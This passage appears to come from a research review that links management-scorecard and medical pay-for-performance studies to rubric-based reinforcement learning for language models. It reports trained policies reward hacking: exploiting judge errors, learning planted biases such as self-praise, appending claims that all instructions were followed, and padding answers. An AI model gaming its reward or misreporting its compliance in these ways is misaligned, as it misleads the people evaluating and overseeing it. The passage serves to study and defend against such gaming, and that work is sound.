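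The managers who had to apply the gate had reason to get around it. In lecture notes on the case, Khan (2007) asks why McGaran's supervisor rated him at par on customer satisfaction in two quarters, and why the head of the business was considering breaking the rule. Khan sees both as examples of a rigid system forcing managers to break its rules, which then undermines those rules. A supervisor who wants to reward a profitable manager can waive the rule or raise the rating that blocks the reward.

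There were also reasons to distrust the customer scores. The survey reached only about 25 customers and may have included services such as cash machines and telephone banking, which a branch manager didn't control. But Khan suggests that the high profits might have come from poor service. Many of the branch's customers might not have returned anyway, so the branch could have saved money on service for several years without losing revenue. If McGaran had then been promoted, the next manager would have had to deal with the damage. The case provides no direct evidence that McGaran did this, but it shows how a customer measure can reveal a problem before it affects profit.

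Khan also criticises the three-level ratings. A manager just below a boundary has a strong incentive to manipulate the numbers, while a manager far below it may give up on the goal for the year. The second problem also arises in GRPO training when a policy must meet every criterion at once but almost never does.

Khan mainly recommends stating the weights, because someone has to reach a single verdict and, without an explicit rule, the supervisor will use an implicit one. He also suggests a continuous scale and a "bonus bank", which pays part of a bonus later and so makes long-term customer satisfaction more valuable to the manager. Stating the weights carries a risk, since staff at GFS gamed an explicit formula. The Citibank evidence shows that people may not enforce a gate when it blocks a reward they want to give, but it doesn't show whether the gate reduced gaming.

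### Experiments on evaluators

Field studies can't easily separate a supervisor's bias from good reasons for discounting a measure. Lipe and Salterio avoided this problem with an experiment in 2000. Their paper, *The Balanced Scorecard*, starts from the common advice that each unit of a company should choose measures that fit its own strategy. Two units will then share some measures (common measures) and have others of their own (unique measures).

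Fifty-eight business students acted as a senior executive of a clothing company and evaluated the managers of two divisions, one selling clothes to teenagers and the other selling work uniforms. Each division's scorecard had 16 measures, eight common to both divisions and eight unique to that division. The researchers varied which division did better on the common measures and, separately, which did better on the unique ones. Only the differences on the common measures affected the students' ratings, though both should have if the students had used the whole scorecard.

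Comparing two managers directly on a common measure is easier than weighing a good result on one measure against a good result on a different one. But by disregarding the unique measures, the participants ignored the ones chosen to reflect each division's strategy.

Later studies found ways to reduce this bias. Banker, Chang and Pizzini (2004) confirmed that evaluators relied more on common measures when they had little information about strategy. When the researchers explained how the measures were linked to a division's strategy, evaluators relied more on the linked measures than on the common ones. Libby, Salterio and Webb (2004) found that evaluators used unique measures more if they had to justify their ratings to a superior or received an independent report on the quality of the measures. Kang and Fredin (2012) tried giving evaluators feedback that stressed the importance of using every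 measure.

The bias doesn't always appear, either. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, reported that evaluators found both common and unique measures informative. The original result is therefore better understood as conditional than as a fixed limit on what people can do.

The remedy closest to a rubric came from Roberts, Albright and Hibbets (2004), in *Debiasing Balanced Scorecard Evaluations*. They had evaluators score each of the 16 measures separately, then combined the scores mechanically using preset weights. Both kinds of measure then affected the result. Rubric-based training with additive scoring works the same way, with a language model as the evaluator. This method guarantees that every criterion enters the total, but not that the weights are sensible.

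A different bias leads evaluators to give subjective measures less weight than objective ones. Dai, Kuang and Tang (2016), in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, asked working professionals to rate the managers of two distribution centres for medical supplies. Both managers had the same record on punctual delivery. One did better on two objective measures, warehouse capacity use and equipment maintenance. The other did better on two subjective measures rated by a vice president, handling emergencies and developing employees' abilities. The researchers told participants that the vice president's ratings had proved about as accurate and reliable as data from the company's systems. Even so, participants rated the manager with better objective results significantly higher.

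In a second experiment, one manager was better at innovation and the other used capacity more fully. Dai and colleagues changed only whether the innovation measure was objective or subjective. When it was objective, the two managers received similar ratings. When it was subjective, the more innovative manager was rated significantly lower. Participants' questionnaire answers suggested that they relied on objective measures because this made their decisions seem more scientific. They did not regard these measures as more important.

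The researchers warn that if subjective measures count for less, employees may move their effort to tasks that their employer can measure objectively. Neither experiment tested this, because the managers being rated were fictional. Still, the experiments and the GFS results together show that a measure's place on a list doesn't reliably indicate how much weight it gets when a person makes the final decision.

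### Doctors paid on more than a hundred indicators

The United Kingdom provided a much larger test in 2004, when it introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework for general practitioners. The scheme had 146 indicators, covering clinical care and the running of a practice, and determined roughly a quarter of a practice's income. Each indicator was worth a fixed number of points, and the scheme paid each practice for its total. It was comparable to a very long rubric with explicit weights and additive scoring.

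Most clinical indicators measured the share of suitable patients who received a particular kind of care or reached a target, such as a certain blood pressure. Payment rose with this share between a lower and an upper threshold. Practices could exclude patients for whom a target was inappropriate, for example because the treatment would harm them or they had refused it. Without these exclusions, the scheme would have rewarded doctors for giving patients treatment they shouldn't have.

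Exclusions also let practices raise their scores without improving anyone's treatment. Suppose a practice has 200 patients with high blood pressure and controls it in 120 of them, a rate of 60%. If full payment starts at 70%, the practice could reach that rate by controlling blood pressure in 20 more patients or by excluding 29 of the 80 whose blood pressure remains high. Excluding them would make the rate 120 out of 171, just over 70%.

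Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) looked for this behaviour in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*. A practice earns more by excluding patients only if it is below the upper threshold. If doctors excluded patients for clinical reasons alone, being above or below the threshold shouldn't have affected how many they excluded. The researchers found that exclusions did respond to the financial incentive, which is evidence of gaming. They also examined whether practices changed the number of patients they recorded as having a disease, which also affected payment.

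Having many indicators did little to block this shortcut. Excluding a patient from one indicator doesn't lower the score on another, so the other indicators didn't provide the check Kaplan and Norton had in mind. A practice could game each indicator separately because it could influence which patients counted towards its own payment.

Doran and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Financial Incentives on Incentivised and Non-Incentivised Clinical Activities*, examined whether the scheme improved care and whether doctors neglected activities it left out. They tracked 42 clinical activities at 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. The scheme paid for 23 of these activities but not the other 19. They used data from before the scheme to project how performance on each activity would have changed without it, then compared these projections with the results from its first three years.

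In the first year, improvement sped up for 22 of the 23 paid activities. It then levelled off, but 14 of them were still better than projected in the third year. The unpaid activities showed no overall effect in the first year. By the third year, their quality was significantly below projections, though still higher than at the start of the period. The researchers conclude that the incentives improved paid care but had a small negative effect on the unpaid activities.

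This is the clearest evidence from organisations that many measures can produce real improvement while moving effort away from unmeasured work. It fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's multi-task theory, but not its extreme cases, because doctors didn't abandon the unpaid activities. Perhaps they cared about their patients, or a consultation for one purpose often helped with another.

The size of both effects is uncertain. The scheme began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no practices outside it for comparison and had to project from earlier trends. Care that is improving quickly can't keep improving at that rate indefinitely, and a projection that ignores this will make the later results look worse. Some of the rise in paid activities may also reflect better record-keeping, because practices had to document care to be paid for it.

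### Which lessons apply to language models

A fixed reward formula avoids several failures that supervisors caused at GFS, such as favouritism and criteria that changed between quarters, because it applies the same weights to every answer to a prompt. Lipe and Salterio's bias is unlikely to arise in GRPO, because all the responses in a group are scored on the same criteria. The hurdles at GFS were unpopular because they were complex, but that isn't a reason to avoid gates in a rubric, since training doesn't require the policy to understand the formula.

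Human biases can still affect the formula before training starts. A developer who sets the weights by hand may overweight criteria that seem scientific or are easy to verify, as the participants in Dai and colleagues' experiments did. A language model that assigns the weights may have learned the same bias from human text, though none of these studies tested this.

A training judge that gives one overall mark also weights criteria subjectively. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, such a mark preserved appropriateness better than a weighted sum did, so implicit weights are not always worse than explicit ones. But a developer can't read implicit weights from a formula. To find out which criteria the judge uses, the developer would have to compare its overall marks with its verdicts on individual criteria, much as Ittner, Larcker and Meyer did with supervisors.

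The tendency to concentrate on measures that are easy to improve appeared as clearly in the medical models trained on a weighted sum as in the staff at GFS, so it doesn't depend on human psychology or on any intention to exploit the formula.

Rubric-based training also has a parallel to the exclusions in general practice. In a standard rubric, the total number of points is fixed for each prompt, so a policy can't remove a criterion it fails. But under some rewards, what gets scored depends on what the response contains. A policy can avoid a penalty that applies only to clinical advice by giving no advice, much as the models in *From Refuse to Richness* avoided unsupported sentences by writing less. Developers who make criteria conditional should therefore test whether the policy is changing which criteria apply instead of improving its answers.

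Other differences make the comparison less reassuring. A policy has no professional standards or reputation to limit how it raises its score. A training run also scores many thousands of responses, while a branch manager receives only a few ratings a year, so training is more likely to find a rare loophole and reinforce it.

A scorecard also has uses that a rubric reward lacks. Gibbons and Kaplan argue that managers can use its measures to inform their judgement rather than to calculate pay. A scorecard that fails as a bonus formula may still help people discuss strategy or notice a problem. GRPO uses a rubric reward only to change the policy, so evidence that scorecards improve management wouldn't show that adding criteria improves training.

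Developers can check for gaming in ways that few employers can. Doran and colleagues' 19 unpaid activities served the same purpose as held-out criteria, but the researchers had to find them in existing medical records, while a developer can write new held-out criteria at any time. Held-out criteria remain a fair test only while they have no influence on training. If a developer keeps choosing the run that scores best on them, the policy will gradually become fitted to them too.

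Developers can also repeat training from the same starting model, with and without a new criterion. GFS couldn't start again from 1993 with different weights, and Britain couldn't rerun the same years without its payment scheme. Repeated training still gives results that vary by chance, so confirming a small difference may require several runs, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

Finally, a developer can keep every response for later review, whereas a health authority can't review every exclusion and a bank can't observe every conversation with a customer. But another language model has to do most of the reading, and it may miss the same problems as the training judge. Human experts can check only a sample, and they will find more gaming by choosing responses whose reward rose sharply during training than by choosing at random.

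## Where models trained on rubrics gain their points

Adding a criterion reduces gaming only if it covers something the rubric missed and the training judge can tell whether a response meets it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested these two conditions separately. They looked for errors by the judge by having stronger judges grade the same responses again with the same rubric. They looked for gaps in the rubric by asking the stronger judges, without the rubric, which response was better overall.

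### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and separately on about 19,800 scientific ones. In each subject, they trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is cheap and fairly weak, and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run. Nothing else differed between the two runs. The held-out panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

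Before training, they compared both judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model. The percentages below are shares of all the criteria checked.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
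| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The weak judge wrongly credits about 10% of criteria, and these errors make up a large share of its credits because the untrained model earned only about a quarter of the medical points by the panel's count. Suppose the model meets 25 of 100 criteria. The judge misses about 7 of those and wrongly credits about 10 others, so more than a third of its 28 credits are wrong before training begins.

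The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well all the judges agreed with medical and scientific experts, using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80 in both subjects, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong judge agreed with experts about as well as the panel did, the panel may be wrong when the two disagree.

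### The exploitation rate

As training goes on, a policy earns some new points by improving and others by exploiting the judge's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 training steps. They looked at new credits, which are criteria that the training judge marked as met at this check but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

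exploitation rate = weight of new credits rejected by the whole panel / weight of all new credits

An invented example with four criteria from the fever rubric shows how this works.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, last check | Judge, this check | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care for a young baby with a fever | 4 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Asks for age and temperature | 2 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
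| Advises giving fluids | 2 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 8, and the whole panel rejects one with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The last criterion doesn't count as an error even though two panel members reject it, so the rate is a cautious estimate. If the judge wrongly credits the urgent-care criterion again at the next check, that error won't count either, because it is no longer new. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) includes such repeated errors by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge rejects.

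With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate rose by about 25 percentage points in both, so larger models exploited the judge's mistakes too.

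A rising rate doesn't by itself mean that the policy is fooling the judge more often. If a policy gains six real points and four false ones, the rate is 40%. If it later gains two real points and four false ones, the rate rises to 67% only because real improvement has slowed. But in the medical run with the weak judge, the policy also lost some of its real improvement in the second half of training. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept climbing. The policy's HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 graded, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.6%. The policy trained with the weak judge still finished better than it started on both measures.

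### Mistakes that both judges made

The most common mistake within the three groups of judging errors described earlier was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, which happened in 33% of cases. The grading instructions required the judge to fail such a criterion unless the response met every part. In another 21% of cases, the response was on the right topic but did not make the required claim.

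The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore attribute the mistakes to general difficulties of checking rubrics rather than to the weaknesses of one model.

Splitting a two-part criterion into two criteria would lengthen the rubric and probably make it easier to judge. But under additive scoring, a response that met only one part would then earn half the points. A developer could avoid this by having the judge check each part separately and giving credit only if the response meets both.

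### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which of the judge's preferences the policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by adding a known bias. An ordinary judge scores each response, and the response earns a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detects a chosen feature. The features were certain words, blessings, self-praise and a particular layout. Gaming then shows up as a rise in the total reward without a rise in the ordinary judge's score.

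The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts, with one planted feature in each run. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs, all except those with blessings in instruction following and the special layout in health. They suspect that training had little to reinforce in those two runs because the policy so rarely produced the features by chance.

In the other runs, gaming began between steps 68 and 478. The timing depended on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. The researchers measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. In instruction following, gaming began at step 116 for the favoured words (odds ratio 1.09), step 301 for the layout (0.86)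 and step 478 for self-praise (0.53).

Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A held-out judge that also favors self-praise can miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned self-praise from instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. This is a good reason to choose a panel of judges from several companies, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, although models from different companies can still share a preference.

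None of these runs varied the number of criteria, but adding more wouldn't have diluted the bonus, because the reward adds it to the finished score. Adding criteria may not dilute a real bias either. If self-praise raises a judge's scores in general, it will probably inflate the scores on the new criteria too.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

The exploitation rate takes a lot of compute to measure, because three leading models have to mark every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less compute and needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when given the rubric.

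At each check, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write those answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. For example, if the average is −1.5 without the rubric and −1.1 with it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.3 and leaves the average with it unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2, because the policy has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

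These answers make a useful target because they score much higher on the rubric. When the untrained model was given the medical rubrics, the panel scored its answers at 0.75. Without them, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The model could evidently meet most of the criteria before training, but it couldn't identify which content to include without the rubrics.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, around the time the panel's reward peaked. The training reward showed no sign of this. Still, stopping at the right moment helped only modestly. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap gave up at most 0.13 points of panel reward out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for the checkpoint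 with the highest training reward.

More seriously, the signal can't detect a fault in the rubric, because the target answers follow the same rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, yet judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Higher marks with the rubric, lower marks without it

Mahmoud and colleagues examined this reversal in most detail for the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

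The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The overall rating fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by about 1 point with the strong judge and 2.3 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.3 with the strong judge and 1.65 with the weak one.

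Judging without the rubric put longer answers at a disadvantage, however. The instructions told the panel to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. On the correctness scale, five or more false claims earned the lowest mark, however long the answer was. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, at about 5,800 characters instead of 2,100, so they had more chances to be wrong. When the model met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answers tended to contain more claims and more false claims, but not a higher share of false ones. The model may therefore have been about as accurate per claim as before. The lower mark doesn't show that it knew less medicine, although a patient who reads more false statements is still worse off.

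The choice of judge matters even more in some subjects. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asked two models, also without giving them a rubric, to compare its weighted-sum policies with the untrained model. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' finding. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained policy. The reversal in medicine therefore appears with several judges and two policies, but the result in science could depend almost entirely on the judge.

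### How little weight the absence criteria carried

To find out where the extra rubric points came from, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The rest didn't fit either type.

| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
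|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or way of communicating | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The policy improved most on disclaimers, which it can attach to almost any medical answer. But because specific statements carried half the weight, they contributed about 6 of the 13.5 points gained, compared with about 3 for disclaimers. Besides adding boilerplate, the policy included more of the medical content that the rubrics required, which is consistent with its higher rating for completeness.

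Absence criteria had too little weight to prevent this. The presence criteria together added about 13.4 points. The policy met 51.6% of the absence criteria before training, so failing all of them afterwards would have lowered its score by only 4.4 points. HealthBench gives absence criteria 22.5% of the weight and presence criteria 76.1%. With those weights, the same improvement on presence criteria would have added 11.3 points, and failing every absence criterion would have subtracted 11.6. When a developer adds a presence criterion to a normalised rubric, the absence criteria lose weight, so failing them lowers the score by less.

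Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the two models on HealthBench's own prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics don't explain these ratings, because the policy had trained on the same presence-heavy rubrics as before and the panel rated the answers without a rubric. A likelier reason is that the prompts were different and the answers grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

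Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following prompts averaging 7.4 expert-written criteria each. On held-out prompts, the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the average answer shrank by a third, from 1,097 tokens to 733. Instruction-following prompts often limit the length or format of an answer or forbid certain content, so a longer answer has more ways to fail. The researchers also used the held-out prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the rise in score is somewhat larger than it would be on new prompts.

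### Adding criteria that forbid gaming

Absence criteria are scarce, so an obvious remedy is to add some. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this but didn't do so. He, Li and colleagues (2025) had already tried it in *AdvancedIF*, while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early runs, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which the judge rewarded. The researchers then added two criteria to every prompt. One required a response without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other required a complete response whose last sentence was not cut off.

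He and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the two extra criteria wrote five jokes. The one trained without them followed most of its jokes with a note on which requirements the joke met, then revised one joke and repeated the whole set several times. They report that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this only with examples and don't report how often the problem occurred.

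These criteria were unusually powerful because a response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing any one of them lost the whole reward. In a weighted sum of eight equal criteria, failing the one against self-praise would lose only an eighth of the reward. A response that praised itself would still score higher overall if the praise led the judge to wrongly credit two other criteria.

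The judge also had to be able to detect the problem. He et al. fine-tuned their judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. They found the original judge much easier to fool. One policy trained with it ended a party invitation with a count of its exclamation marks and a series of "final" rewrites. But the self-praise returned when they removed the two criteria, so the better judge was apparently not enough on its own.

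Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a similar approach for creative and emotional writing. They examined responses with suspiciously high rewards from early training runs, sorted the tricks by type and wrote a rubric to catch them. In later runs, failing this rubric could cancel the reward from all the others. They report that this prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and let them train for longer. They don't give figures for this either.

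The same researchers built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, probably the largest at the time. In their experience, relying on a single rubric invited gaming, but adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, whether people or language models wrote them. Their defence worked better because they wrote it after seeing what the policy did, but for the same reason it covers only tricks the policy had already used.

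By contrast, Gunjal and colleagues tested pitfall criteria that a language model had written in advance, and found that they made no difference to the HealthBench score. The instructions for writing the criteria defined a pitfall as a common mistake or omission, so some of them may have been requests for more content.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can find out what a rubric misses before training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that can't be answered from the available evidence, where an honest response has to say so. In one example, an answer that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 points more than the honest one.

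*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such answers to repair rubrics. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a second model confirms the flaw, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric penalizes this error.

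The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Repairing the rubrics raised accuracy from 70.1% to 77.1%, averaged over nine test sets. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks they used, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6%. The average number of criteria there rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from better criteria.

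The flawed answers were essential. Average accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible flaws, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. This fits Huang and colleagues' experience that the useful criteria come from seeing an actual failure.

Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three small models. Repaired rubrics outperformed unrepaired ones on all five measures with all three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3% with repaired rubrics and 18.2% with unrepaired ones. They regard the gains that remain after such corrections as indirect evidence of less gaming. But they didn't track the training reward against a held-out judge, so the experiment can't show whether the policies found new ways to game the rubrics.

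### Incomplete rubrics or a bad formula

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal in medicine to incomplete rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. Both groups trained Qwen models on medical rubrics from the RubricHub collection, so who wrote the rubrics is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments show that better judging isn't enough. Their strong judge agreed with experts as well as the panel did, yet the policy's answers still got worse overall. The experiments don't show that omissions from the rubric were the cause, because the researchers never trained a policy on a more complete one. The link between presence criteria, length and false claims is a correlation, and each setting had only one training run. A policy collecting easy points under a weighted sum would produce much the same results, with longer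 answers, more disclaimers and no improvement on absence criteria.

The strongest evidence for the other explanation is that grouping the same criteria in the scoring formula, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Omissions can't explain that third, because both versions of the rubric left out the same things. But grouping doesn't account for the other two thirds, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges that no criterion forbade needless tests or burying the main decision in other material.

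Judge errors probably also contributed to the gains. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the untrained model's answers while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After training with the weighted sum, that share rose to nearly half.

The two main explanations are compatible, and the results suggest that both are partly right. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, combining ProRubric with the extra criterion about scope and relevance raised appropriateness by 17.1 points, nearly the sum of their separate gains. If both changes had corrected the same fault, combining them should have helped little more than using one. However, ProRubric also rewords the criteria and adds failure clauses, so this result doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would use a strong judge to train policies under two formulas, each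 with and without the same set of absence criteria, and keep the total weight of those criteria equal in both formulas.

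## How the weights should be set

Grouping and gating leave a developer fewer weights to choose, but some always remain. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and the criteria behind a gate still need weights. Economists have studied the same choice for bonus plans since the 1980s. Their answer is a useful starting point, although part of it doesn't apply to a model.

### What economists recommend

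In 1989, Banker and Datar studied an agent who makes a single kind of effort, which the principal can observe only through noisy measures. If the noise in each measure is unrelated to the noise in the others, each weight should be proportional to the measure's sensitivity divided by its variance. Sensitivity is how much the measure rises per unit of effort, and variance reflects how much it moves by chance. Suppose a salesperson's revenue rises by 2 per unit of effort, with a variance of 4, and a customer survey score rises by 1, with a variance of 1. The ratios are 2/4 and 1/1, so the survey should get twice the weight of revenue, even though it responds less to effort.

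A noisier measure gets a lower weight because most people dislike risk. If a bonus depends partly on luck, the employer has to offer higher pay to make the job attractive.

When the agent has several tasks, the weights also determine how much effort goes to each. For two measures with unrelated noise, Feltham and Xie's solution amounts to

v₁ = (B₁ − O·v₂) / (S₁ + r·σ₁²)

and exchanging the subscripts gives the formula for v₂. The symbols have these meanings:

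- v₁ and v₂ are the weights, or the pay for each point on the two measures.
- B₁ is the value to the principal of the effort that one unit of weight on measure 1 produces. To calculate it, multiply the measure's response to each task by the value of that task, then add the results.
- O is the overlap between the measures. For each task, multiply the two measures' responses, then add the results.
- S₁ is the overall sensitivity of measure 1, the sum of its squared responses to the tasks.
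- r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, and σ₁² is the variance of the noise in measure 1.

A measure should get more weight if it rewards valuable effort, and less if it is noisy or if another measure already rewards the same effort.

In the earlier clinic example, if there is no noise, the formula again gives weights of ½ each to the count of advice and patients' recovery. If recovery is noisy enough that its r·σ² is 4, its weight falls to ¼ and the weight on advice rises to ¾. The doctors then put only half as much effort into judging urgency, because recovery is the only measure that rewards it.

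Datar, Kulp and Lambert (2001) analyse this trade-off in *Balancing Performance Measures*. A weighting that represents the firm's aims more faithfully may expose the agent to more risk. They also find that a measure's weight need not rise when the measure becomes more sensitive. If recovery in the clinic without noise rose by 4 instead of 2 for each unit of effort on urgency, the best weight on recovery would drop from ½ to ¼, because the same weight would motivate twice as much effort.

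### What changes when the agent is a model

A policy is risk-neutral, so r is zero and the noise term disappears. With a single task, Banker and Datar's ratio is then irrelevant, because any mix of measures that gives the right total incentive works equally well. With several tasks, the value of the effort, the overlap and the sensitivity still matter.

Budde analyses this case without risk. Kaplan and Norton had worried that a bonus formula could pay a manager well for reaching only some of the objectives, so they suggested a gate, which pays a bonus only if the manager reaches minimum levels on a whole set of critical measures. Budde finds no theoretical support for this worry if the measures can be combined to represent the principal's aims and the weights are optimal. Rubrics rarely meet either condition. They leave out some qualities, and the people who write them don't know how strongly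 each criterion responds to different ways of changing an answer.

Random errors in the judge's verdicts still slow learning, because they make the updates less accurate. The formula doesn't cover the judge's systematic errors, because it treats noise as random, and an agent can't exploit random noise.

### Correcting the weights for gaming

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies measures that people can manipulate. Its main example is a credit score. Borrowers can improve some of its inputs without becoming more likely to repay, for example by spreading their spending over several cards.

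In Ball's model, a person raises a figure by its weight times their ability to distort it. Suppose a figure has a weight of 0.5. If every borrower has a distortion ability of 2, every borrower's figure rises by 1, and the lender can subtract 1. If half the borrowers have an ability of 4 and the rest have none, half the figures rise by 2 and the rest don't change, so the lender can't tell a reliable borrower from an unreliable one who games the score.

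The most accurate score gives some figures less weight than their statistical value would justify, which makes distorting them less worthwhile. It gives others more weight, so that the score is still right on average. Under Ball's assumptions, the reduction in weight should be larger when people differ more in their ability to distort a figure. It should also be larger when the undistorted figure would be more informative, so the best predictor may need the largest reduction.

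GRPO already makes one of these corrections, since subtracting the group's mean removes any inflation that all the responses share. If the judge credits a disclaimer criterion in every response, whether or not the disclaimer is adequate, the criterion has no effect on that group. A criterion does harm when it gives undeserved credit to only some of the responses, and it should then get less weight. The comparison with Ball's model is limited because a policy, unlike his borrowers, can change its real quality, and a lower weight also reduces its reward for real improvement.

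Ball also considers a lender who can commit to a decision rule in advance, as a developer does by writing a reward formula. Under similar assumptions, every weight should then be smaller still. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) likewise finds that a decision-maker can gain by committing to underuse manipulable data. A developer using GRPO can't apply this advice by shrinking all the weights in proportion, because halving every weight also halves the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which leaves each advantage the same. Scaling down the whole reward therefore doesn't produce the weaker incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Stopping training early or strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model comes closer to doing so.

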